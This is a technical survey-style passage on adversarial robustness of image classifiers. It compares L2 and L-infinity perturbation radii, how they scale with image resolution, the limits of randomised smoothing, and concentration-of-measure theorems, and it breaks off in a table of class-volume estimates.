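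The L2 radius equivalent to a given L-infinity radius can differ greatly between real networks. Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, tested two ImageNet networks, a ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and a DeiT-S (a vision transformer), that other researchers had trained against L-infinity perturbations. At an L-infinity radius of 4/255, their robust accuracies were almost equal, at 36.7% and 35.6%. At an L2 radius of 2, the ResNet-50 had 15.6% and the DeiT-S had 40.1%, so no single L2 radius can be equivalent to 4/255 for both.

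Training can also change the rate. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that training on a mix of clean images and small attacks approximately adds a penalty on the gradient's dual norm. For L-infinity training this is the L1 norm, and penalising it tends to concentrate the gradient on fewer values by pushing many entries towards zero. Consistent with this, Araujo and colleagues found that their L2 attack concentrated its changes much more against an L-infinity-trained network than against an ordinary one.

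This rule is therefore best suited to analysing a particular network. It cannot set a common benchmark in advance, because the rate is known only after training and varies from image to image. It also ignores the curvature of the loss. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the first-order term dominated in their experiments, but note that higher-order terms may matter more for perturbations of finite size.

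### Equal difficulty

A researcher can also match radii by experiment, training networks at several radii in each norm, testing each network at its own training radius, and pairing the radii that give equal robust accuracy. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* argues that comparing perturbation types requires choosing the radius for each carefully, because attacks get stronger as the radius grows. By its criterion, an attack at the largest radius of each type should either substantially reduce accuracy even after adversarial training or change images enough to confuse people.

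MadryLab's CIFAR-10 results give a rough estimate of the L2 radius that corresponds to an L-infinity radius of 8/255. Its L-infinity network had a robust accuracy of 53.29% at that radius. Its L2 network, trained at a radius of 0.5, had 70.11% at 0.5 and 40.22% at 1.0. Linear interpolation between these gives 53.29% at an L2 radius of about 0.78. A network trained at a larger L2 radius would probably keep that accuracy at a somewhat larger radius, so the matching radius is likely to be a little above 0.78. This is close to the equal-volume radius of 0.84, but the Wong results on MNIST suggest that the two are not always this close.

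Matching by difficulty has the advantage of using robust accuracy, the quantity that matters to a trainer. However, the matching radius depends on the architecture, the training data and the strength of the attacks, so it can change as methods improve. Robust accuracy also cannot show which norm is harder once it has been used to choose the radii.

The *Transfer* paper partly avoids the problem by training over a wide range of radii and looking for conclusions that hold throughout. It finds L2 training "weakly better" than L-infinity training at every L-infinity radius where L-infinity training helps, and this result does not depend on any particular conversion between radii.

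### The customary pairs

The table applies the formulas to the usual L-infinity radii. All the figures are calculations.

| Rule | *c* | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet at 224 pixels, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal volume | 0.484 | 0.84 | 2.95 |
| Formula of Wong and colleagues, counting all input values | 0.564 | 0.98 | 3.43 |
| Equal harm, normally distributed gradient | 0.798 | 1.39 | 4.86 |
| Equal change per value | 1 | 1.74 | 6.09 |
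| Customary L2 radius | 0.29 on CIFAR-10, 0.49 on ImageNet | 0.5 | 3.0 |

The customary pairs of L-infinity and L2 radii imply different conversion factors *c*. The L2 radius of 3.0 on ImageNet is almost exactly the equal-volume radius, but 0.5 on CIFAR-10 is well below it. Applying the CIFAR-10 factor to ImageNet would give an L2 radius of 1.75, and applying the ImageNet factor to CIFAR-10 would give 0.86. Croce and Hein's choice of 2 for ImageNet gives *c* = 0.33, which is much closer to the CIFAR-10 factor.

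At the usual radii, the L2 attacker is weaker relative to the L-infinity attacker on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. When researchers compare L2 and L-infinity training at these radii, a difference between the norms that appears on only one dataset may come from this mismatch alone.

### What matching leaves unequal

L2 and L-infinity balls of equal volume contain almost entirely different perturbations when the dimension *d* is large. Araujo and colleagues prove that the fraction of volume the two balls share approaches zero as *d* grows. In two dimensions, a circle and a square with the same area and centre share 91% of that area.

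On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, for example, a random point in the cube has an L2 length close to 1.00, while the ball of equal volume has a radius of only 0.84. A point in the cube would have to be about 20 standard deviations shorter than average to lie in the ball too. The published proof takes the mean square of a random value between −1 and 1 to be 2/3, when it is 1/3. Correcting this does not affect the limit, but it makes the bound much weaker. At *d* = 3,072, the corrected bound on the shared fraction is about 10⁻¹³.

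In tests by Araujo and colleagues, CIFAR-10 networks trained against L2 or L-infinity attacks also partly resisted attacks in the other norm. The two attack radii gave balls of roughly equal volume, and an ordinary network had 0% accuracy against either attack. Against the L2 attack, L-infinity training gave 37% accuracy and L2 training gave 52%. Against the L-infinity attack, L2 training gave 37% and L-infinity training gave 43%. Each kind of training provided most of the protection of the other, although none of the perturbations used in these tests lay in both balls. These results support a milder conclusion than the paper's claim that defences built for one norm are inadequate against the other. The overlap between the balls determines what a guarantee in one ball covers in the other, but a network can also resist perturbations outside the ball it was trained on.

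The overlap also depends on the kind of attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the label, instead of using the full radius. Against an ordinary network, 70% of the perturbations it found lay in both balls. After L-infinity training, the attack still succeeded on every image, but only 29% of its perturbations lay in both balls, and the rest lay in the L2 ball alone.

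L1 and L-infinity perturbations differ more. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, attacked ordinarily trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. None of the perturbations from either attack lay in the other norm's ball. On CIFAR-10 the radii were 2 for L1 and 2/255 for L-infinity.

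### Conflict between norms

Separate balls do not by themselves prevent a network from being robust in both norms. In the concentric-spheres example of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, however, the L2 distance from the data to the L-infinity-optimal boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*, so the best boundary for L-infinity is a poor one for L2. They conclude that, in general, no single boundary is optimal in every norm.

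In this example, the best L2 boundary is the sphere midway between the two classes. It has the same smallest L-infinity distance from the data as the L-infinity-optimal boundary, which is 1/√*d*, or 0.018, for spheres of radius 1 and 3 at *d* = 3,072. Choosing the L-infinity-optimal boundary instead loses nearly all of the L2 robustness without increasing this smallest distance.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use the result to dispute a claim by Schott and colleagues that Mądry's L-infinity-trained MNIST network overfits to the L-infinity metric. Schott and colleagues had attacked the network in L2 and found that its accuracy fell to 35%. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell reply that the network learned the boundary it was trained to learn, which differs from the best boundary in L2. They point out that a network proposed by Schott and colleagues had the reverse problem, with 80% accuracy under L2 attacks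 and 8% under L-infinity attacks.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that there must be a trade-off between robustness to different types of perturbation in a simple statistical model of data. They found similar trade-offs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where networks trained on several attacks at once were less robust to each attack than networks trained on that attack alone. On MNIST, training on L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together gave a robust accuracy of only 50%. They attribute part of this to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become less useful for finding adversarial examples, so the attacks used in training fail even though the network isn't robust.

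### Protection through the convex hull

Robustness in two norms can protect against attacks in a third. If a linear classifier correctly classifies every point in an L1 ball and an L-infinity ball around an image, it also correctly classifies every point on a line segment between the two balls, because its boundary is flat. It is therefore robust throughout their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains both.

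The L2 ball that fits inside the hull is larger than one might expect. Let *w* be the classifier's weights and *m* the gap between its score and the threshold. Robustness at an L-infinity radius of ε∞ means that *m* ≥ ε∞‖*w*‖₁, and robustness at an L1 radius of ε₁ means that *m* ≥ ε₁‖*w*‖∞. The squared L2 norm of *w* is at most ‖*w*‖₁ × ‖*w*‖∞, so the L2 distance to the boundary satisfies

$$\frac{m}{\|w\|_2} \;\ge\; \frac{m}{\sqrt{\|w\|_1\,\|w\|_\infty}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\varepsilon_1\,\varepsilon_\infty}.$$

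Croce and Hein (2019) derive the exact radius, which is very close to √(ε₁ε∞) for the values in use and does not depend on *d*. With the CIFAR-10 radii of 12 in L1 and 8/255 in L-infinity, their formula gives an L2 radius of 0.614 (the 2022 paper prints 0.6178), which is larger than the customary 0.5. If the classifier were known to be correct only inside the two balls themselves, the guaranteed L2 radius would be 0.219. For ImageNet, they use 255 in L1 and 4/255 in L-infinity, which gives an L2 radius of 2.

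The guarantee is exact only for flat boundaries. Many neural networks are linear within small regions of the input space, so Croce and Hein conjectured that it would hold approximately for them. To test this, they took a CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity attacks and briefly fine-tuned it on L1 and L-infinity attacks at several pairs of radii. The pairs ranged from an L1 radius of 6 and an L-infinity radius of 16/255 to radii of 24 and 4/255, all with the same product. The convex hull argument predicts the same L2 robustness for every pair, while counting only the two balls predicts L2 radii from 0.13 to 0.44. The networks had similar L2 robustness at all the pairs, consistent with the convex hull argument.

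Networks trained from scratch in this way were almost as robust to L2 attacks as networks trained on L2 attacks directly. At an L2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a small residual network trained only on L1 and L-infinity attacks had a robust accuracy of 66.4%, against 68.7% for the same architecture trained on L2 attacks. But it was less robust in the two norms it was trained on than networks trained on one norm alone, with a robust accuracy of 43.0% instead of 48.1% for L-infinity and 53.0% instead of 59.5% for L1.

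Protection inside the convex hull of the two balls is also incomplete for neural networks. Tramèr and Boneh built attacks that blend two types of perturbation in varying proportions. A blend may lie outside both balls, but it stays inside their convex hull, so a linear classifier that is robust in both balls would resist it. However, the blended attacks further reduced the accuracy of Tramèr and Boneh's adversarially trained networks.

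## What happens to a radius when the same picture has more pixels?

When a picture gains pixels but its content stays the same, an unchanged L-infinity radius allows the same visible change, while an L2 radius must grow in proportion to the side length to do so. A classifier can always shrink the enlarged picture before classifying it, so extra pixels need not make robustness harder, although trained networks may still fail to benefit.

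### Copying pixels

Replacing each pixel of a picture with a *k* × *k* block of identical copies multiplies the side length by *k* and the input dimension *d* by *k*², without adding any detail. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shafahi and colleagues enlarged small images such as MNIST digits in this way to study the effect of dimension.

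Enlarging two pictures by replacing each pixel with a *k* × *k* block of copies does not change their L-infinity distance, which is the largest difference between corresponding values. Their L2 distance grows by a factor of *k*, because each squared difference now occurs *k*² times. The enlargement does not change their root-mean-square (RMS) difference, which is the L2 distance divided by √*d*, where *d* is the number of values in each picture. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measure the size of an image perturbation by the square of the RMS difference, the mean squared error.

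The L2 norm of a perturbation scales with resolution in the same way. Adding 2/255 to every value of a 32×32 image produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.43. The same change to the 224×224 copy looks identical but has an L2 norm of 3.04.

When pictures are enlarged from 32 to 224 pixels per side by copying pixels, the L2 distance between any two of them grows sevenfold. The L2 diameter of an L-infinity ball of fixed radius also grows sevenfold, so it stays the same fraction of that distance. The diameter of an L2 ball of fixed radius doesn't change, so relative to that distance it shrinks to a seventh of what it was.

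### Shrinking the picture first

Real photographs contain detail that copied pixels lack, so the argument also has to work in the other direction. Let a classifier divide a large picture into *k* × *k* blocks and replace each block with its average, separately for each colour channel. If an attacker changes the *k*² values in one block by δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the block's average changes by

$$a = \frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k^2}\delta_j .$$

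The absolute value of an average is at most the largest absolute value among its terms. So if every |δ*ⱼ*| is at most ε, then |*a*| is too, and averaging turns a perturbation with an L-infinity norm of ε into one with a norm of at most ε.

For L2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the square of a sum of *n* numbers is at most *n* times the sum of their squares. With *n* = *k*², this gives

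$$a^2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{k^4}\cdot k^2\sum_{j=1}^{k^2}\delta_j^2 \;=\; \frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k^2}\delta_j^2 .$$

Adding up all blocks and channels and taking the square root shows that a perturbation with an L2 norm of *r* shrinks to one with a norm of at most *r*/*k*. The norm is exactly *r*/*k* when the attacker changes all the values in each block by the same amount.

A classifier for small pictures can classify large ones if the averaging step is placed in front of it. The combined classifier gives a large picture the same answer that the original gives the shrunken version, so its clean accuracy is the same. If the original withstands every perturbation up to an L-infinity radius of ε, so does the combined classifier. If the original withstands every perturbation up to an L2 radius of *r*, the combined classifier withstands every perturbation up to *kr*. Averages of pixel values between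 0 and 1 also lie between 0 and 1, so the shrunken picture is always a valid input.

These limits can even help the defender. In a block that is half black and half white, an attacker who may raise each value by ε can brighten only the black half, so the average rises by at most ε/2. At the lower resolution, the same block is a single grey pixel, whose value can rise by the full ε.

At a fixed L-infinity radius, the best attainable combination of clean and robust accuracy therefore cannot worsen as resolution increases. It may improve, because the classifier can also use the extra detail in larger pictures. A fixed L2 radius becomes a weaker requirement as resolution increases. For example, a classifier that must withstand an L2 radius of 0.5 on pictures 224 pixels wide can shrink them to 32 pixels wide, and then needs to withstand a radius of only 0.071.

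This supports the intuition of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues that higher resolution should help image classification. They note that neighbouring pixels become more correlated as images grow, and look for the cause of vulnerability in the classifiers instead of the images. Singh and colleagues say that raising the resolution at a fixed L-infinity radius makes the attack stronger. The two views are compatible because the attacker keeps an enlarged copy of every low-resolution perturbation and gains many new ones, but the defender can average most of the new ones away.

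### Matching L2 radii across resolutions

The figures in the table are calculated by scaling the usual L2 radii in proportion to side length. The proof requires *k* to be a whole number, but the table uses the ratio of side lengths whether or not it is a whole number.

| Image side (pixels) | Radius matching 0.5 at 32 pixels | Radius matching 3.0 at 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 0.86 |
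| 224 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 512 | 8.0 | 6.9 |

The customary L2 radius grows sixfold from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, while the side length grows sevenfold. Relative to side length, the L2 radius is therefore 14% smaller on ImageNet, and the L-infinity radius is 50% smaller. Both norms set a tighter limit on ImageNet, even though the L2 radius is a larger number there. The tenfold increase in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* is more than the side length alone would justify.

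The match is in the visible size of a change, not the difficulty of the task. CIFAR-10 images are not shrunken ImageNet images, and the two datasets have different classes.

### Which perturbations survive shrinking

Averaging preserves smooth perturbations and weakens those that vary from pixel to pixel. Suppose an attacker works within 8/255 on a 224-pixel image, and the classifier averages it down to 32 pixels in 7 × 7 blocks. The effect on a block depends on the pattern:

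- If the attacker brightens the whole block by 8/255, the average rises by the full 8/255.
- If the attacker raises or lowers each value by 8/255 at random, the average changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.1/255. Independent noise always fades by a factor of *k*.
- A checkerboard of increases and decreases leaves 25 changes in one direction and 24 in the other, so the average changes by only 0.16/255. In blocks with an even side length, the checkerboard cancels completely.

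A slow change in brightness across many blocks behaves like the first case and survives almost intact.

An attacker can change the large image in 150,528 − 3,072 = 147,456 independent directions without affecting any block average. These extra dimensions greatly change the volumes of the two balls, but moving in them doesn't affect a classifier that first shrinks the image by averaging blocks. An ordinary network lacks this protection because it may respond to patterns that averaging removes.

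### Limits of the averaging argument

The argument shows that a good classifier exists, but training may not produce it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report that networks became easier to fool as the resolution of the same pictures increased. Their finding is about trained networks, so it does not contradict a result about the best possible classifier.

The gap in clean accuracy between an ordinary network and a robust one can also grow with resolution, even if the best robust classifier gets no worse. Suppose the two networks reach 90% and 80% on small pictures. If fine texture raises the ordinary network to 95% on large pictures, but the robust network cannot safely use that texture and stays at 80%, the gap grows from 10 to 15 percentage points.

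The L-infinity result holds for any shrinking filter whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1, but that condition isn't enough for the L2 result. If a program shrinks the image by keeping one pixel from each block, an attacker can put the whole perturbation into the kept pixels, and the factor of *k* disappears.

Bicubic filters can enlarge an L-infinity perturbation because some of their weights are negative. When one common version samples halfway between pixels, it uses weights of −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16 in each direction. Their absolute values add up to 1.25, or 1.56 over both directions, so a perturbation of 8/255 could grow to 12.5/255. Low-resolution images made with such filters differ slightly from block-averaged ones, so a classifier's accuracy may not be exactly the same on both.

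### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one with a provable L2 radius. It adds random Gaussian noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 norm below

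$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise at each input value, *p_A* is the probability of the most common answer, and *p_B* is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to the matching point on a standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. With σ = 0.5, *p_A* = 0.99 and *p_B* = 0.01, the radius is 1.16 for an image of any size.

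The two-class proof uses the least robust classifier that fits the observed probability *p_A*. This classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's perturbation. Moving the image a distance *t* towards that boundary lowers the probability of the original answer to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p_A*) − *t*/σ), which stays above one half while *t* < σΦ⁻¹(*p_A*). Because such a classifier exists, nobody can prove a larger radius from the probabilities alone.

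More noise allows a larger radius but makes images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 67% clean accuracy with σ = 0.25 and certified a correct answer for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1.0, clean accuracy was 44%, and they certified 12% of images at a radius of 3.0. Sampling also limits the radius, which can't exceed about 3.8σ with 100,000 noisy copies per image and 99.9% confidence, even if every copy receives the same answer.

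Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate more noise. They show a photograph of a hummingbird at two sizes, both with noise of σ = 0.5. The bird is easy to recognise at 224 pixels but not at 56. Their argument responds to the concern that smoothing might offer less on large images, because a given L2 radius means less there and *d* does not appear in the formula.

They also prove this for block averaging. The average of four independent noise values, each with a standard deviation of 2σ, has a standard deviation of σ. Doubling the noise and averaging 2 × 2 blocks before classification therefore turns a smoothed classifier for small pictures into one for pictures with twice the side length. The new classifier gives the same answers and has twice the certified L2 radius. By the same reasoning, using *k* × *k* blocks multiplies the radius by *k*, as in the shrinking argument above.

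### The L-infinity barrier

An L2 guarantee of *R* also gives an L-infinity guarantee of *R*/√*d*, because the L2 ball contains the L-infinity ball of that radius. This conversion loses a lot for large images. Certifying 4/255 on a 224-pixel image this way requires an L2 radius of 6.09, about twice the largest in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results. With 100,000 samples, the noise standard deviation σ would have to be at least 1.6, well over the full brightness range.

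Three papers from 2020 examined whether other kinds of noise could avoid the factor of √*d*. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each value. Its proof uses a classifier that adds up the input values and compares the total with a threshold. The noise in this total has a standard deviation of σ√*d*, because independent noise partly cancels. An attacker who raises every value by ε raises the total by ε*d*, which overcomes the noise once ε is on the order of σ/√*d*.

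Changing the shape of the noise does not help much. Kumar and colleagues found that the probability of a correct answer on CIFAR-10 depended on the noise's variance but hardly on its shape. Uniform noise from a cube has a worse bound, which falls in proportion to 1/*d* if the cube's width stays fixed, even though this noise might seem suited to an L-infinity attacker.

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) consider any noise distribution that gives a guarantee for every base classifier. Such a distribution must stay almost the same after any shift within the L-infinity ball, including shifts to its distant corners. They prove that the noise variance must grow linearly with *d* for 99% of the input values, and conclude that dividing the L2 radius by √*d* is almost the best possible method.

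For a radius of 4/255 to hold whenever the top two classes differ in probability by more than 0.1, Blum and colleagues' bound requires RMS noise of at least 0.29 for images 32 pixels wide and 2.04 for images 224 pixels wide. They expect this kind of noise to overwhelm the useful information in large enough images.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) proved a still more general limit, which applies even if the noise distribution varies from image to image. A method that uses only the probability of a correct answer under noise cannot certify useful accuracy beyond an L-infinity radius on the order of 1/√*d*, or beyond an L2 radius that stays constant as *d* grows.

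### Why averaging can avoid the barrier

The 2020 results are compatible with block averaging, which preserves the L-infinity radius at any resolution. The required noise grows by a factor of *k*, but averaging *k* × *k* blocks reduces independent noise by the same factor. In the example based on Blum and colleagues' bound, averaging 7 × 7 blocks would reduce the noise from 2.04 to 0.29. Averaging can recover the picture even when noise hides the individual pixel values, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information.

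The theorem of Yang and colleagues excludes this solution because it counts smoothing as useful only if some base classifier can still distinguish any two inputs at a distance of 1 or more after the noise is added. In L-infinity, this includes two pictures that differ only in one value, which is 0 in one and 1 in the other. Yang and colleagues call the requirement very mild, but a classifier that averages large blocks can barely distinguish such a pair, and it does not need to if both pictures show the same object.

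Kumar and colleagues acknowledged the averaging argument and tested it on CIFAR-10 at 8, 16 and 32 pixels per side, training a separate network for each size. Of the noise levels they tried (0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0), the highest at which they could certify the median image was 0.12 at 8 pixels, 0.25 at 16 and 0.5 at 32. This level roughly doubled each time the side length doubled, as averaging predicts, although the levels tried are too far apart for a precise test. At a fixed noise level of 0.12, accuracy on noisy images rose enough with resolution that even the L-infinity radius grew.

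They regard this as an artificial case, because real high-resolution datasets usually involve tasks that could not be done with low-resolution images. Between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the certified L2 radius did not grow much, so the L-infinity radius fell by almost the full factor of seven. ImageNet is also a harder task, with 1,000 classes, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of resolution. It also keeps the noise fixed, whereas the averaging argument requires the noise to grow.

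### Later attempts

The 2023 survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* reports thorough theoretical work on the dimension problem but little work on solving it. It names two solutions, dimensionality reduction (for example, by block averaging) and double sampling.

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measures how often the base classifier is correct under two noise distributions instead of one. The second is confined to a small ball around the image. The standard guarantee has to allow for a flat boundary close to the image, because the overall error rate doesn't show where the errors are. If the classifier makes no errors in the small ball, such a boundary is impossible, and a larger radius can be proved.

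Under that assumption, with a suitable noise distribution and a sufficiently large *d*, Li and colleagues prove a certified L2 radius of at least 0.02σ√*d*. For a 224×224 colour image, this bound is 7.8σ if the dimension is large enough for the theorem. Ordinary smoothing with 100,000 samples can certify at most about 3.8σ. Dividing the bound by √*d* gives an L-infinity radius of 0.02σ at any resolution, or 2.6/255 for σ = 0.5. They found that a well-trained ImageNet classifier may satisfy the assumption for a significant portion of images. Their method also certified larger radii than ordinary smoothing on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with 100,000 samples.

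*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) addresses the same problem, starting from a bound by Wu and colleagues on the L2 radius. The bound is 5/√*d* times the radius of a ball that contains a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ at each value, the ball's radius grows like σ√*d*, so the bound stays near 5σ despite the 1/√*d* factor, which agrees with the formula of Cohen and colleagues. The bound shrinks with *d* only if the total length of the noise stays fixed, which would mean adding less noise to each value as the image grows.

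## Does a fixed radius in high dimension force a loss of accuracy?

Several theorems show that when the input dimension *d* is large, nearly every image lies close to one that the classifier gets wrong, whatever the classifier. They assume that each class of images spreads widely over the space of possible images. Classes of photographs do not, so the theorems do not show that a fixed radius forces a loss of accuracy on real images. The main opposing argument uses the distances between classes to show that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for the images in standard datasets, but it does not show that anyone can train one that works on new images.

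The theorems limit robust accuracy directly and clean accuracy only indirectly. A classifier can label every clean image correctly even if each one has an adversarial example nearby. Choosing the most robust classifier lowers clean accuracy only when a different classifier is the most accurate on clean images.

### Concentration of measure

In high dimension, a region that fills half of a space is often close to almost every other point in the space, an effect called concentration of measure. On a globe of radius 1, extending the northern hemisphere 0.05 past the equator raises its share of the surface from 50% to 52.5%. On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the same extension raises the share to 99.7%. A point on that sphere has 3,072 coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so the size of each coordinate is typically about 0.018. The point's height above the equator is one of these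 coordinates, so almost every point lies within 0.05 of the equator.

Of all regions that cover half of a sphere, the hemisphere grows the least when widened, a result known as an isoperimetric inequality. The conclusion therefore holds for the decision regions of any classifier, however complicated their boundaries. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) explains a related inequality for Gaussian noise, where the slowest-growing regions are half-spaces, which lie on one side of a flat boundary.

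Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trace the use of such geometry to a 2018 paper by Gilmer and colleagues on two classes of points on concentric spheres. According to Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, the experiments used 500 dimensions and found adversarial examples on the spheres, where the data lie. A boundary midway between the two spheres avoids these errors, so geometry alone does not force them. But even a small error rate puts most of the data close to an error. For example, if a classifier mislabels 0.1% of a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, at least half of the sphere lies within about 0.14 of an error.

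### The theorem for images

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a version for the cube of valid images. They assume that each class has a probability density of at most *U*. A density of 1 everywhere would make all valid images equally likely. Take any classifier, and any class to which it assigns at most half of the cube. With at least the following probability, a random image from that class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε:

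$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

The published statement has 2π in the exponent, but the proof supports π, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out. The proof has four steps:

1. The images that the classifier assigns to other classes fill at least half of the cube.
2. Widening that half by ε covers at least a share Φ(√(2π) ε) of the cube, whatever its shape, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This follows from the inequality for Gaussian noise, because a simple function turns Gaussian noise into uniformly distributed images and shrinks all distances by a factor of at least 2.5.
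3. Correctly classified images with no adversarial example must lie outside the widened region, so their total volume is at most the fraction in the formula.
4. A class with a density of at most *U* can have at most *U* times that volume as its probability of being safe.

With *U* = 1 and ε = 1, the formula gives 99.3% for every *d*, but the change to each value shrinks as *d* grows. An L2 length of 1 is an RMS change of 4.6/255 at 32 pixels, 0.66/255 at 224 pixels and 0.29/255 at 512 pixels. Under these assumptions, a change too faint to see could fool any classifier on large images.

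The number of classes hardly affects this result. *U* = 1 only if every class is uniform noise, and then there is nothing to classify. If ten classes divided the cube equally, *U* would be 10 and the guarantee at ε = 1 would still be 93%. With 1,000 such classes, the guarantee at ε = 1.5 would be 91%.

In a related argument, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, apply an isoperimetric inequality to the region that a classifier mislabels, for uniformly distributed inputs. For the cube, the inequality of Shafahi and colleagues implies that if a classifier mislabels 1% of valid images, at least half of all valid images lie within 0.93 of a mislabeled one, and at least 99% lie within 1.86.

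*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies the same geometry to a network's weights instead of its images. It proves that adversarial examples exist for various convolutional networks with random weights. The proof does not require images to be spread over the cube, but it does not cover trained networks.

### Why the theorem says little about L-infinity

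The formula also holds when ε is an L-infinity radius, because the L-infinity ball contains the L2 ball of the same radius, but it is almost useless at the usual L-infinity radii. For two classes that each fill half of the cube (*U* = 2), the formula gives a negative number at 8/255, while the exact expression in step 2 gives 6.3%.

The guarantee cannot be much stronger than this for every classifier. For example, a classifier might assign images to one of two classes by whether a single input value is above or below 0.5. At a radius of 8/255, an attacker can change its answer only if that value is within 8/255 of 0.5. That holds for 6.3% of uniformly distributed images at any *d*. Shafahi and colleagues likewise note that some regions grow almost as slowly in L-infinity as their bound allows.

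This fits the earlier result that a fixed L-infinity radius does not necessarily become harder to withstand as resolution rises. Concentration of measure mainly threatens L2 robustness, and that threat depends on *U* staying small.

### Image classes fill little of the cube

Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by copying pixels and showed that *U* need not stay small. For these images, the L2 radius at which every classifier must fail with a given probability grows in proportion to the side length, so the growth of *U* exactly cancels the effect of the extra dimensions.

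Shafahi and colleagues also compared MNIST digits, enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, with CIFAR-10. The two datasets have almost the same input dimension (3,136 and 3,072) and ten classes each, but the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this mainly to the greater complexity of the CIFAR-10 images. Because the comparison covers only particular networks, it cannot show how much of the difference would remain for any classifier.

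If a class lies on a surface of lower dimension than the cube, its density is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Shafahi and colleagues suggest thickening the class by adding random noise to every value. With noise of up to 8/255, the density can still be as high as about 16<sup>*d*</sup>, so this alone does not make *U* small. A classifier could also avoid the theorem's conclusion by answering "don't know" over most of the cube, but an attacker could then push images into that region.

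Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, showed that robustness actually requires classes to occupy very little volume. They scale images to fit in an L2 ball of radius 1. If a classifier makes errors on at most a share δ of images at an L2 radius of ε, then for at least one class, some set *S* contains a share of at least 1 − δ of the class and satisfies

$$\mathrm{Vol}(S) \;\le\; C\,e^{-d\varepsilon},$$

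where *C* is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to the class. Every image in *S* must lie at least ε inside that region. Removing a layer of thickness ε from a high-dimensional region removes almost all of its volume, so *S* must be tiny.

On CIFAR-10, the cube of valid images fits in a ball of radius 27.7, so an L2 radius of 0.5 becomes 0.018 when that ball is scaled to radius 1. The set *S* can then have at most about 10⁻²⁴ of the region's volume. For a radius of 3.0 on ImageNet at 224 pixels, the limit is about 10⁻¹⁰¹¹. The *d*-th root of the volume ratio gives the ratio of widths, so *S* has to be only 1.8% narrower than the region on CIFAR-10 and 1.5% narrower on ImageNet.

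Small volume alone does not guarantee robustness, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if the classes also lie far enough apart. In one of their examples, all points lie on a sphere of radius 1. One class lies near a pole, at distances distributed uniformly between 0 and 0.1, and the other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. With a perturbation radius of 0.01, an attacker can move only about a tenth of the first class across a flat boundary at distance 0.1 and, when *d* is large, almost none of the second. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee here because the first class's density is unbounded at the pole.

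### Measuring the volume of real classes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much volume real image classes occupy. They used photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed), photographs of food (Food-30) and pictures from ten image generators (ResynthDB). For each class, they found the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the images vary most, then the next most, and so on. They then measured the smallest box, aligned with those directions, that contained every image. From its volume they calculated

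$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln \mathrm{Vol}}{d}.$$

A value of 0.82 means that the box has an average width (the *d*-th root of its volume) of *e*<sup>−0.82</sup>, or 0.44.

| Image set | Average class, 32 pixels | Average class, 96 pixels | Whole set, 32 pixels | Whole set, 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.43 | 2.31 |
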